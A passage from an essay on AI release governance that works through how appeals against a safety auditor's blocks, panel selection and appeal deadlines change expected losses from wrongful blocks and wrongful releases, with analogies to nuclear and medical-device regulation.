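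Appeals can still correct many of an auditor's mistakes. In the earlier calculation, the auditor reviewed 100 findings of safety, rightly blocked two and wrongly blocked 9.5. Suppose the company always appeals, and a panel lifts 80% of the mistaken blocks and 20% of the correct ones. That leaves 1.9 mistaken blocks and 1.6 correct ones, so the share of blocks that are correct rises from 17% to 46%.

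But the auditor missed three other wrong findings, and no company will appeal against a favourable opinion. If only the company can appeal, appeals can remove blocks but never add them, which is the best reason to let specialists appeal too. If a company biologist challenged one of those three findings and the panel agreed with her 80% of the time, the average number of wrong releases prevented would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. Biologists would also challenge some sound findings, which would cause extra delays.

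Some of the company's advantage comes from its control of the evidence. If the company produces records on appeal that it had kept from the auditor, the appeal body would do better to admit them and give the auditor time and money to examine them. Refusing to consider them might block a safe model because of a clerical failure. The company could pay into a fund for this work, without choosing who received the money.

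### Finding a panel that hasn't already taken sides

A panel is useful only if its members can notice a mistake that the company's specialists missed. Suppose each expert has an 80% chance of judging a dispute correctly. If three experts make their mistakes independently, a majority will be right about 90% of the time. If all three learned the same assumptions and always agree, the panel will be right only 80% of the time, the same as a single expert.

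In a field as small as biosecurity, the real figure is probably between the two. Strict conflict-of-interest rules reduce the influence of loyalty but not of shared training.

The NRC lets the dissenter propose names for one seat on the panel, which gives an unpopular view a better chance of a fair hearing. If that seat goes to a friend of the dissenter, the other members can still outvote them. An AI panel could let the auditor and the company each propose one member and have a regulator appoint the third. Members should also write down their initial views before they meet, because three independent opinions are more informative than one shaped by the most senior member.

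### Who benefits from a slow appeal

A slow appeal can give the side favoured by the interim rule what it wants, even if that side eventually loses. Peck lost his appeal, but the reactors would have run for those 14 months even if he had won. If an AI model is in service for six months before a better one replaces it, a 60-day appeal takes up a third of that time.

In this calculation, the value of an appeal depends on its speed. Let D again be the loss from a needless six-month delay, and H the average loss from a wrong release. If an appeal takes two months, each mistaken block that the panel lifts causes a loss of only a third of D. The total loss from needless delays falls from 9.5D to about 4.4D, and the auditor's power to block is worthwhile if H exceeds about 2.8D, compared with 4.75D without appeals. An appeal that takes six months is worse than none, because it saves the company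 no time but still lets some dangerous models through, which raises the threshold for H to about 5.9D.

A deadline helps, but the rules must also say what happens when the panel misses it. Under the medical device rules, the notified body may then go ahead with certification. Under a similar rule, an AI company would have little reason to answer the panel's questions promptly, because a missed deadline would leave the decision with an auditor who might be easier to persuade.

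If the block stands during the appeal, the company has a strong reason to hand over its data quickly. But a slow panel would also harm a company that didn't cause the delay, so the block shouldn't last indefinitely. One reasonable rule would keep the block in place for 60 days, plus any time the company took to produce records. A regulator would then have to renew it with written reasons or let it lapse.
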